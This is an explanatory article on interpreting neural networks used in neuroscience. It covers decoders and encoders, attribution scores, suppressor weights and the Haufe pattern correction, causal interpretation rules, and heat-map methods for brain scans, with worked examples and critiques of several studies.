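# Interpretability of neural networks used in neuroscience

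## What it means to interpret a network in neuroscience

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. A computer adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network can do a chosen task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Neuroscientists use these networks to infer stimuli and intentions from brain recordings, to predict how neurons will respond, and to express working hypotheses about what a brain circuit computes. Interpreting a network means finding out how it turns its inputs into outputs. Neuroscientists usually also want to use that explanation to learn about the brain, which is where most of the difficulty arises.

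### Units, weights and training

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units come in layers, and those between the input and the output are hidden units. In the plainest design each layer receives input only from the layer before it, which Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write as

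r⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾ r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the activity of layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ the table of weights leading into it, b⁽ˡ⁾ its biases and f the nonlinear function. Two other designs matter in neuroscience. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself at the next moment, so it can hold information over time.

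The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (half the squared difference, for instance). The computer calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how sharply the loss would rise if each weight or bias increased slightly, and moves each one a small step in the opposite direction: Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the weights and biases, L is the loss and η is the step size. After many thousands of these steps, the network may do its task very well. The researcher chooses the task, the layout and the training rule, but nobody chooses what each hidden unit does. Yang and Wang therefore call a trained network "merely the prerequisite" for the analysis that might yield understanding.

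### Four jobs for a network

A decoding model predicts a stimulus, a behaviour or a diagnosis from brain data. Success on data it has not seen shows only that the recordings contain information about the thing predicted, in a format the decoder can use. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. This decoder should work even on recordings from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different activity there. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to test the decoder on other cats and dogs, and even a good result does not show whether the region responds to the shape of the ears or the eyes. For sensory areas, a decoder also predicts the stimulus from the brain's response, which is the reverse of how the brain processes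 the stimulus, so it is a poor candidate for a description of what the brain does. The exception is a decoder that predicts the subject's own choices or judgements, since it runs in the same direction as the brain.

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus or task. It can therefore serve as a hypothesis about the brain's computation, and predictive success is evidence for that hypothesis, though the strength of this evidence is easy to overrate. Suppose a neuron's response is 3L + R, where L and R are the brightness of a left and a right patch. A model with the features L and R fits the response perfectly, but so does a model with the features "total brightness" and "difference in brightness", because 3L + R = 2(L + R) + (L − R). Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a good fit that the brain uses the particular features the modeller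 chose.

A task-trained network learns a task, such as recognising objects, without using brain data, and researchers compare its hidden units with neurons only after training. Yang and Wang describe a classic case in which Yamins and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks to categorise images. In networks that categorised better, a weighted sum of the units could also better predict the responses of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. This supports the conclusion that neurons may respond as they do because of the task and its constraints, since training a network on that task under those constraints is enough to produce activity like the brain's. It does not show that evolution or development produced the brain's activity in the same way.

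A data-fitted network is trained to reproduce recordings or behaviour. Researchers can then use it in place of the neurons or the animal to run experiments that would take far too long in the laboratory. A good fit alone shows only that the network reproduces the measured relation between inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026), a study of networks that turn brain recordings into speech, likewise cautions that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model's internal patterns reflect how the brain works. The four jobs overlap. For example, a network fitted to predict neurons' responses to images is both data-fitted and an encoding model.

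### Why a network that hides nothing is still a black box

Anyone with a network's file can read every weight and the activity of every unit. No neuroscientist has had such complete access to a brain. Thompson writes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that such a network is completely transparent in one sense, and that the feeling that something is still missing suggests a goal other than this kind of transparency.

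Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, applies the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of intelligibility to brain models. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. An old-fashioned model of a visual neuron, which adds up the light in one region and subtracts the light in another, passes because scientists can see that more light in the first region will produce more spikes. A list of a million weights fails because the only way to learn what it implies for a new image is to run it.

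"Opening the black box" can mean at least three things: identifying which inputs drove a particular output, working out what the hidden units compute along the way, or determining whether the brain computes the result in the same way. Doing one does not accomplish the others. Much of the overclaiming in this field comes from identifying the inputs that drove an output and then discussing the finding as though it showed how the brain works.

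### Which inputs drove the output

An attribution is a score for how much each input or hidden unit contributed to one output of a network. The simplest score is the gradient, taken with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. It measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Another simple score, input times gradient, multiplies that rate by the input's actual value.

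A decoder might estimate arm speed from the spike counts of two neurons, x₁ and x₂, using the formula y = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. If the first neuron fires once and the second fires ten times on a trial, the output is 3 + 5 = 8.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes on this trial | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | 5 |

The first neuron is six times as important as the second when scored by the gradient, but the second is more important when scored by input times gradient. Both scores are correct. The gradient measures how sensitive the decoder is to one extra spike, while input times gradient divides the output of 8 between the two neurons, with silence as the baseline. A paper that reports "the important neurons" without naming the score is incomplete, because the ranking depends on which score was used.

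In a nonlinear network, these scores apply only at the input values where they were computed, and the products may no longer add up to the output. Suppose the second neuron affects the output only above 12 spikes, so that y = 3x₁ + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − 12). On the same trial, it now scores zero by both methods, although a burst of 20 spikes would have raised the output by 4.

A high score also does not show that a neuron carries the signal, because a decoder can rely heavily on a suppressor, an input that carries no information about the target but helps to cancel noise in other inputs.

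### What the hidden units compute

Input attribution depends only on the relation between a network's input and output, so two networks with the same relation get the same scores even if they work differently inside. Such a pair is easy to build. For example, both networks could report how much two spots, a and b, differ in brightness, regardless of which is brighter.

Networks A and B each take the brightness of a left spot, a, and a right spot, b, and each has two hidden units. In A, the first unit computes max(0, a − b), which is positive only when the left spot is brighter, and the second computes max(0, b − a), which is positive only when the right spot is brighter. A's output is their sum. B's first unit is the same as A's, but its second computes b − a, which can be negative. B's output is twice the first unit plus the second. When a = 5 and b = 3, A outputs 2 + 0 = 2 and B outputs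 4 − 2 = 2. When a = 3 and b = 5, both output 0 + 2 = 2. The two networks have the same output and the same gradients for every pair of brightnesses.

Recording from the second unit or silencing it would distinguish the two networks. With a = 5 and b = 3, silencing the unit leaves network A's output at 2 but changes network B's to 4. Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms produce the same measured output.

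Degeneracy also appears in networks that nobody designed to show it. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes more than 35,000 recurrent networks trained to remember a cue over a delay. The networks held the memory in sequences of activity, which were generated by two distinct mechanisms. In some networks the activity passed through a region of states where it changes very slowly, and in others it followed a closed loop. Which mechanism appeared depended on the task and the training settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) similarly reports that, even with the same task and loss, different random starting weights led training to different internal structures. A trained network is therefore only one of the possible solutions, and a mechanism found in it may be there only because of its starting weights.

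Silencing units is the natural remedy, but neuroscientists have long experience with its pitfalls. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw two distinctions from that experience. First, a system may not use all the information present in it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from many areas, but the activity of only some of them predicts how people categorise it. Second, a component may not perform the function that is lost when it is removed. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in zebra finches, they also upset other circuits downstream and the song breaks down at once, but the birds recover when the region is permanently destroyed.

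According to *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, fully explaining a circuit can in the worst case require a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with only twenty hidden units has about a million subsets of units to silence. Real networks may well require fewer experiments, but researchers can't assume this in advance.

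### Whether the brain does it the same way

The usual evidence that a network resembles the brain is a prediction score, which means little without a noise ceiling. Neurons respond differently to repeats of the same stimulus, so no model that receives only the stimulus can predict every response exactly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas define the noise ceiling as the highest accuracy achievable given the noise in the data. Suppose differences between stimuli contribute 6 to the variance of a neuron's spike counts, and random variation between repeats contributes 4. A perfect model of the stimulus-driven part would then explain 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent, of the variance in single responses. A network that explains 54 per cent has reached 90 per cent of the ceiling. If the experimenter averages four repeats of each stimulus, the noise variance drops to 1 and the ceiling rises to 6/7, or about 86 per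 cent, so a network that explains 54 per cent of the variance in the averaged responses has reached only about 63 per cent of the ceiling.

Even a network that reaches the ceiling has matched only outputs, and only for the stimuli in the test. Networks A and B would both reach it, and at most one of them could be the mechanism in the animal. Matching a network's parts to parts of the brain would bring a researcher closer to that mechanism. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, argue that the two fields have different standards of interpretability for this reason. AI researchers want to know how a model's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need the components to correspond to something in their own science, such as a brain area or a known type of feedback. Network A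 is entirely interpretable by the first standard, but a physiologist can't look for its two hidden units in the animal until someone proposes which cells correspond to them.

Some theorists think this alignment will be easier to achieve than the examples of degeneracy suggest. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple biological facts, combined with the demands of a task, yield models that predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. Such facts rule out many of the interchangeable descriptions that make the feature fallacy possible. In the example of the two patches, a neuron that signalled L − R would have to fire at a negative rate whenever the right patch was brighter, so a brain that needs this difference must code it in some other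 way. The same constraint excludes network B as given above, but not a version that adds a constant background rate to its second unit. Researchers still have to check, for each circuit, how many descriptions these constraints rule out, and Hu and colleagues seem right that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world outside it.

### Can an opaque model explain anything?

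Chirimuuta thinks that when a network predicts neural activity very well but nobody can say how, neuroscience has gained prediction but lost understanding. The argument is based on devices that record from the motor cortex and turn the activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded movement with the population vector algorithm, which assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and adds up those directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. Two of its assumptions about the motor cortex are false, but its output is easy to follow: if the "down" neurons fire strongly and the "left" neurons moderately, the arm moves down and slightly left. Later decoders, still linear, smoothed the result with a continually updated prediction of the path. Recurrent networks then outperformed these decoders, but nobody could describe in words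 how the networks relate firing to movement. Chirimuuta finds the same sequence in models of the visual system.

On this account, the trade-off between prediction and intelligibility arises because the function a neural system computes is complicated and nonlinear. A network predicts well by approximating that function, and in doing so it loses the features that made the old models intelligible. Those models could be drawn as wiring diagrams, their assumptions about the neural code were explicit, their outputs rose in proportion to their inputs, and the function they computed was written out. Chirimuuta thinks better analysis tools would help only to a limited extent, because the complete equation of a trained network would have too many nonlinear terms for anyone to understand it intuitively. Chirimuuta restricts the claim to networks used as instruments for finding the function a neural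 system computes.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner argue against conflating understanding a model with using it to understand a phenomenon. They concede that simple models are easier to understand, "perhaps tautologically so". But scientists want to understand the phenomenon, and they do so to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it, answer many questions about it and intervene in it. In their toy example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob perfectly understands his model, which adds up two predictors, but it predicts badly. Alice's model has five predictors that approximate the real factors. She mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth term, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, even though she only partly understands her model.

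The example shows that there is no trade-off in principle. It is less convincing as a picture of neuroscience, because Alice has her model's formula and the terms of that formula correspond to the real factors. Training a network provides neither the formula nor the correspondence. Crook and Kästner address the missing formula. They distinguish an explanation that is not given from one that is not simple, and expect analysis after training to provide what training does not. The correspondence is harder to obtain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational forces, the results made no sense, and the law they implied changed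 with the subset of data examined. The network's internal terms did not approximate those in Newton's law.

That result is evidence against the idea that a model that predicts accurately will also have the right structure. But it does not restore the case for the trade-off, because the failure was discovered only by probing the model, which is the kind of work Crook and Kästner recommend. They call it an empirical question whether complex models deliver deeper understanding in practice, and Chirimuuta accepts that taking a network apart can generate hypotheses about real circuits. They still differ on how often they expect the effort to be worthwhile, which has to be settled circuit by circuit.

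Some of the quarrel is also about the word "explain". Thompson warns against a pun in the literature, where a model that "explains" 60 per cent of the variance has only predicted it. Scientific explanation answers a question about why something happens, and Thompson sets out several forms it can take:

- A causal-mechanistic explanation names the parts and activities that produce the phenomenon, as the opening and closing of ion channels explains the nerve impulse. On a strict version of this view, the variables of a model must correspond to identifiable components of the mechanism.
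- A functional explanation breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities and shows how they combine, like the stations of an assembly line. It can leave the physical parts out.
- A minimal-model explanation shows why systems that differ in their details behave alike. One abstract model, for example, accounts for the way a whole class of neurons with different molecular make-up turns input current into firing.

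A network trained to recognise objects may be a poor account of the brain's mechanism, because its parts don't match, and still be a fair functional explanation of how recognition could proceed in stages. For this reason, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues consider the title question of their paper, *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, badly posed. They ask researchers to specify which phenomenon the model should explain and which of its features they attribute to the brain. They also point out that both the network and the mapping from its units to neurons can be hard to understand. The mapping is usually a large table of regression weights, and better tools for looking inside the network would not make it clearer.

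## Why a large decoder weight need not mark a brain signal

Weights can mislead even in a model that has no hidden units. The simplest decoders of brain recordings are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of their inputs, or channels. The channels may be the scalp electrodes of an electroencephalogram (EEG) or the voxels of a functional MRI scan (fMRI), which are small cubes of tissue whose blood oxygen the scanner tracks. To choose between two conditions, the decoder compares the weighted sum with a threshold.

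Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, explain how to train and test a decoder, using magnetic recordings from 160 sensors around the heads of twenty volunteers. The volunteers looked at pictures of 48 objects, half of them animate. The researchers trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate objects and tested it on an object left out of the training. A score reliably above the 50 per cent expected from guessing shows that the recordings contain information about animacy, but not which sensors carry it. Drawing the classifier's weights over the head and looking for the largest ones can pick out the wrong sensors.

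### A channel that records only noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest, s, plus a strong distractor, d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The signal is x₁ − x₂, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's because subtracting channel 2 removes the noise in channel 1. This makes channel 2 a suppressor. Its weight is not a fitting error, since the decoder would be worse without it.

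A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from the same paper, two channels have correlated noise, but only channel 1 differs between the two conditions. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. The channels can also be moments in time. A decoder that detects a stimulus by subtracting earlier activity from later activity will have large weights on the periods before and after the stimulus, and a careless reader might conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus appeared.

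Small weights are also hard to interpret, because when two voxels are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may select one and drop the other, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a weight map to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. These problems don't matter to an engineer who only wants a decoder to move a paralysed patient's cursor accurately.

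### Turning weights into a pattern

The correction of Haufe and colleagues replaces the question of how to combine the channels to recover the signal with the question of how strongly the recovered signal shows up in each channel. Let x be the channels, W the weights and ŝ the decoder's estimate of the signal, all with their averages subtracted. The decoder is ŝ = Wᵀx. The model that runs in the opposite direction is

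x = Aŝ + ε

where A is the pattern to be found and ε is whatever the estimated signal leaves unexplained. The one condition on ε is that it does not correlate with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging over all samples gives

E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ]

The last term is zero by the condition on ε. Since ŝᵀ = xᵀW, the left side is ΣₓW, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Writing Σₛ for the covariance of the estimated signal leaves ΣₓW = AΣₛ, and so

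A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

In the two-channel example, let s and d be independent, each with a variance of 1. Channel 1 then has a variance of 2, channel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for channel 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for channel 2. Dividing by the variance of the estimated signal, which is 1, gives the correct pattern, (1, 0), and a stronger heartbeat would not change it.

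Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels. The signal made up 10 per cent of the data, a distractor 60 per cent and random noise the rest. They trained logistic regression classifiers and correlated each resulting map with the true pattern of the signal.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.65 |
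| Weights, with a penalty on large weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the condition | 0.87 |
| Corrected patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties, which many researchers use to get tidier maps, helped only partly. All three maps still had large weights in a corner that contained only the distractor. These weights recurred across 100 simulated data sets, so a significance test would not have removed them.

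A single small source of current in the brain produces a smooth voltage pattern on the scalp, so real EEG offers a physical check. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms of about ten cycles per second from a recording of a relaxed person with closed eyes. The corrected patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the voltages a single source would produce, while the raw weights correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

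For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the correction produces a pattern proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, which a researcher could calculate without training a decoder. The correction adds information mainly when the fit includes a penalty or when there is no known target.

The pattern also depends on how well the decoder extracts the signal. A decoder with weights (1, −0.5) cancels only half of the heartbeat, so the formula gives the pattern (1.2, 0.4), and the noise channel appears to carry a third as much signal as channel 1. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The formula also cannot separate processes that occur together. If volunteers blink more in one condition, the channels near the eyes will correctly stand out, because they vary with the condition. Finally, the formula applies only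 to linear decoders.

### Which causal claims the two kinds of model support

Even a correct pattern shows only that a channel varies with the condition, but neuroscientists often want to say that activity in one place causes something else. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out when such claims are justified in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. This depends on whether the condition comes before the brain activity, as a stimulus does, or after it, as a response does.

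Encoding and decoding models test channels differently, and a channel can pass one test without passing the other. An encoding model tests whether the channel on its own varies with the condition, while a decoding model tests whether it adds information about the condition beyond what all the other channels provide.

When the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, nothing else can have influenced both the stimulus and the brain, so a channel that varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. Passing the decoding test does not show that a channel is an effect of the stimulus, since the heartbeat channel passes without being one. An effect of the stimulus may also fail the test. If a stimulus drives region 1 and region 1 drives region 2, then region 2 is an effect of the stimulus, but it may fail because region 1 already contains all the information about the stimulus that region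 2 could add.

Experimenters cannot assign responses at random. An unmeasured process may drive both a channel and the movement that follows, so a channel that varies with the response is only a possible cause of it. Combining the two tests narrows things down:

| Varies with the condition by itself | Adds to the other channels in decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
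|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Weichwald and colleagues say that suppressors, which are in the third row, provide "brain state context". They object to calling suppressors confounds because that row's combination of results shows that the suppressor influences other channels or shares a cause with them.

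The rules are stricter than common practice. One review cited a correlation between two brain regions as support for the view that the amygdala strengthens memory by modulating the hippocampus. If that view is right, amygdala activity should vary with memory but give no further information about it once hippocampal activity is known. Even if both predictions held, the hippocampus might be driving both the amygdala and memory, so the data would justify concluding only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

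Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG from 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in six components of the recordings. It varied with the instruction in all six, but only two components, over the sensorimotor and visual cortex, improved decoding. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four, including three in areas linked to attention, only indirectly.

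This conclusion relies on accepting a negative result. The researchers treated a component as irrelevant if its p-value exceeded 0.10, and one of the four had a p-value of 0.126, so more data could easily change its status. The rules also assume that no two influences cancel exactly. An influence is "direct" only relative to the measured channels, so an unrecorded region could still lie in between.

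The correction of Haufe and colleagues fits this scheme because it derives an encoding model from a linear decoder. Zero covariance between a channel and the condition guarantees that they are independent only if all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise, the channel can depend on the condition in a way that no linear model detects.

### Gradients inherit the problem

For a linear decoder, the gradient with respect to the inputs is simply the list of weights, so a gradient map gives the heartbeat channel as much importance as the signal channel. A nonlinear network has a different gradient for each input, but suppressors can still score highly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show this with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

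x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The task is to decide whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best solution uses x₃ to remove the distractor from the other two channels and multiplies the results: (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the channel that contains only the distractor has the highest score.

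Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method called PatternLocal, which applies the linear correction in the neighbourhood of one input at a time:

1. Choose the input to explain and, if it is large, simplify it, for example by grouping the pixels of an image into patches.
2. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near that input. The usual tool is LIME, which blanks out random sets of patches, runs the network on each altered image and fits weights w to the outputs.
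3. Take the real training data, simplified in the same way, and calculate the linear model's output ỹ for each example. Examples close to the chosen input count for more.
4. Calculate how strongly each feature h varies with that output:

a = Cov(h, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here a is the corrected map, and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when data are scarce. When λ = 0, the formula is the same as the earlier one for a single estimated signal, except that nearby examples have more influence. The method uses ỹ instead of the true label because a map computed from the label would describe the task rather than the network.

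In the example with two signals, ỹ = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = −s₁ + 2s₂. The distractor cancels, so x₃ has no covariance with ỹ, and the corrected map is proportional to (−1, 2, 0).

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, which is reasonable only for a broad neighbourhood. In a very narrow neighbourhood that weights all directions equally, the channels vary about equally and independently of one another, so the correction has no effect and the map reduces to the gradient. The map therefore depends heavily on the width of the neighbourhood, which the researcher has to choose.

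### How well PatternLocal works

One of the two benchmarks, XAI-TRIS, consists of 64 × 64 pixel images in which simple block shapes determine the class and noise fills the background. The ground truth is known because the shapes are known. Smoothing the noise correlates neighbouring pixels, which creates suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also beat them when the shapes moved and rotated, but only in unsmoothed noise. In smoothed noise, two simple edge detectors that don't use the network did as well or better. In a separate test on smaller images, the other methods' maps got worse as the share of correlated noise grew, while PatternLocal's stayed stable. This is good evidence that the correction deals specifically with suppressors.

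The other benchmark uses real brain scans with artificial lesions, which the network must classify as compact or irregular. Gjølbye and colleagues report two errors, and lower is better for both. The distance error measures how far a map's importance would have to move to match the lesions. The mass error is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance error, whole map | Mass error, whole map | Distance error, top scores only | Mass error, top scores only |
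|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, did better than PatternLocal on whole maps. PatternLocal had the lowest distance error only after the researchers discarded all scores below 0.9, and even then 83 per cent of its remaining importance lay outside the lesions. They attribute these errors to the patches, which spread moderate scores over large areas, and note that the mass errors of the gradient methods varied greatly from scan to scan. But these figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" across both benchmarks.

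The tests also gave PatternLocal an advantage it would lack with real recordings, for which neuroscientists have no known answers. The researchers tuned each method's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, to bring its maps as close as possible to the known answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal has four such settings and the plain gradient has none. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each input, and the inputs have to line up with one another, as brain scans in a standard position do, unlike everyday photographs.

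### Swapping activity inside a speech decoder

Attribution methods leave the network unchanged, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* describes what happened when researchers altered a decoder's hidden activity. The data came from one person with electrodes inside the brain, who spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently or imagined saying them. The decoder used a convolutional layer and three recurrent layers to turn the recordings into spectrograms, which show a sound's energy at each frequency over time. The decoded spectrograms correlated with the true ones at 0.752 for spoken, 0.725 for imagined and 0.569 for mimed sentences.

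The researchers then ran the decoder on an imagined sentence, replaced all the activity in one layer with activity from the same sentence spoken aloud, and ran the remaining layers. The score was 0.954, and it was the same when they started with a mimed sentence. Putting activity from an imagined sentence into a spoken one gave only 0.177. They concluded that the gap between the types of speech comes mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from the quality of the brain signals.

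That does not follow, because the later layers receive only the activity of the layer before them, so replacing a whole layer discards the recipient's recording. The output is what the decoder produces for the spoken sentence, which explains why the imagined and mimed scores are identical. The swapped activity was computed from a recording of spoken speech, which may well have been better than the recipient's. By the same reasoning, the swaps should have reproduced the ordinary scores of 0.752 and 0.725. The paper does not explain why they gave 0.954 and 0.177.

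The evidence for a "compact" set of important units has a similar weakness. The researchers kept 16 of the 64 convolutional channels from the right spoken sentence and filled the rest with activity from another spoken sentence, so no activity from imagined speech remained in the layer. The chosen channels scored 0.666, compared with 0.564 for a random block of 16, so they seem to carry more information about the sentence. In the reverse direction, with imagined activity going into spoken sentences, the chosen and random blocks both scored 0.575.

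When the researchers mixed the activity for two types of speech in varying proportions, the scores changed smoothly, which they took as a sign that the types lie on a continuum. But a network like this is a continuous function, so gradually changing its activity will gradually change its output whether or not the types form separate categories.

Swaps of single units are more informative, because they leave the rest of the recipient's activity in place. No single unit made much difference. As the researchers replaced more of the most influential units, decoding first improved and then got worse. It improved most when they put activity from spoken sentences into mimed or imagined ones. The most helpful unit also varied with the sentence. Even in the most consistent case, which moved activity in the recurrent layers from spoken to mimed speech, 69 different units were the most helpful for at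 least one of 200 sentences.

The interventions changed numbers in one trained decoder, not activity in the participant's brain, so they can show what causes that decoder's output but not what causes speech. A hidden unit may affect the output because it carries the speech signal or because it helps cancel noise that several electrodes share, as channel 2 does in the two-channel example. To learn which electrodes carry the signal, researchers would have to test whether each electrode's recording, taken alone, varies with speech. To show that the tissue there helps produce speech, they would have to stimulate or silence it.

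## Heat maps of brain scans tested against known answers

A network that reads a whole brain scan has about seven million input voxels, so researchers usually draw its attribution scores over the scan as a heat map. They often judge the map by whether it looks plausible, because nobody knows which voxels the network used. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building prediction tasks with known answers. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs to test whether a heat map changes when the network has learned something different.

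### Three ways to compute a heat map

The plain gradient map of an image is usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. They altered a photograph too slightly for anyone to see, and the gradient for a single pixel still changed sharply. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this many times and averages the maps:

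M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M(x) = ∂S/∂x is the gradient map of the output S, n is the number of noisy copies, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. They preferred a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's intensity range and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

Averaging also picks up effects that the gradient misses. In the earlier decoder, y = 3x₁ + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − 12), the second neuron matters only above 12 spikes, so its gradient at 10 spikes is zero. With noise of standard deviation 2, about 16 per cent of the noisy copies exceed 12 spikes, and SmoothGrad gives the neuron a score of about 0.08. For a linear decoder, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad returns the weights, including any large weights on suppressors.

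Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until it reaches the voxels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance, R, to stay the same from layer to layer. The simplest rule, now called LRP-0, splits the relevance of unit k among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

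R(i←k) = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activity of input unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. The relevance of unit i is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.

Many other rules also keep the total constant. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), LRP-0 usually gives noisy maps when applied throughout a network, so researchers tend to reserve it for the layers near the output. In the other layers they often use the αβ-rule, which shares out positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on one photograph classifier, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 has three inputs, which contribute 4,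 1 and −3:

| Rule | Input contributing 4 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (the z⁺ rule) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2, so requiring a constant total does not determine which rule is right. The z⁺ rule assigns no relevance to an input that lowered the sum by 3.

GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the voxels. Each feature map Aᵏ in that layer records how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the output y over all Z positions to get one weight per feature, and then add up the weighted maps:

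gₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, L = max(0, Σₖ gₖAᵏ)

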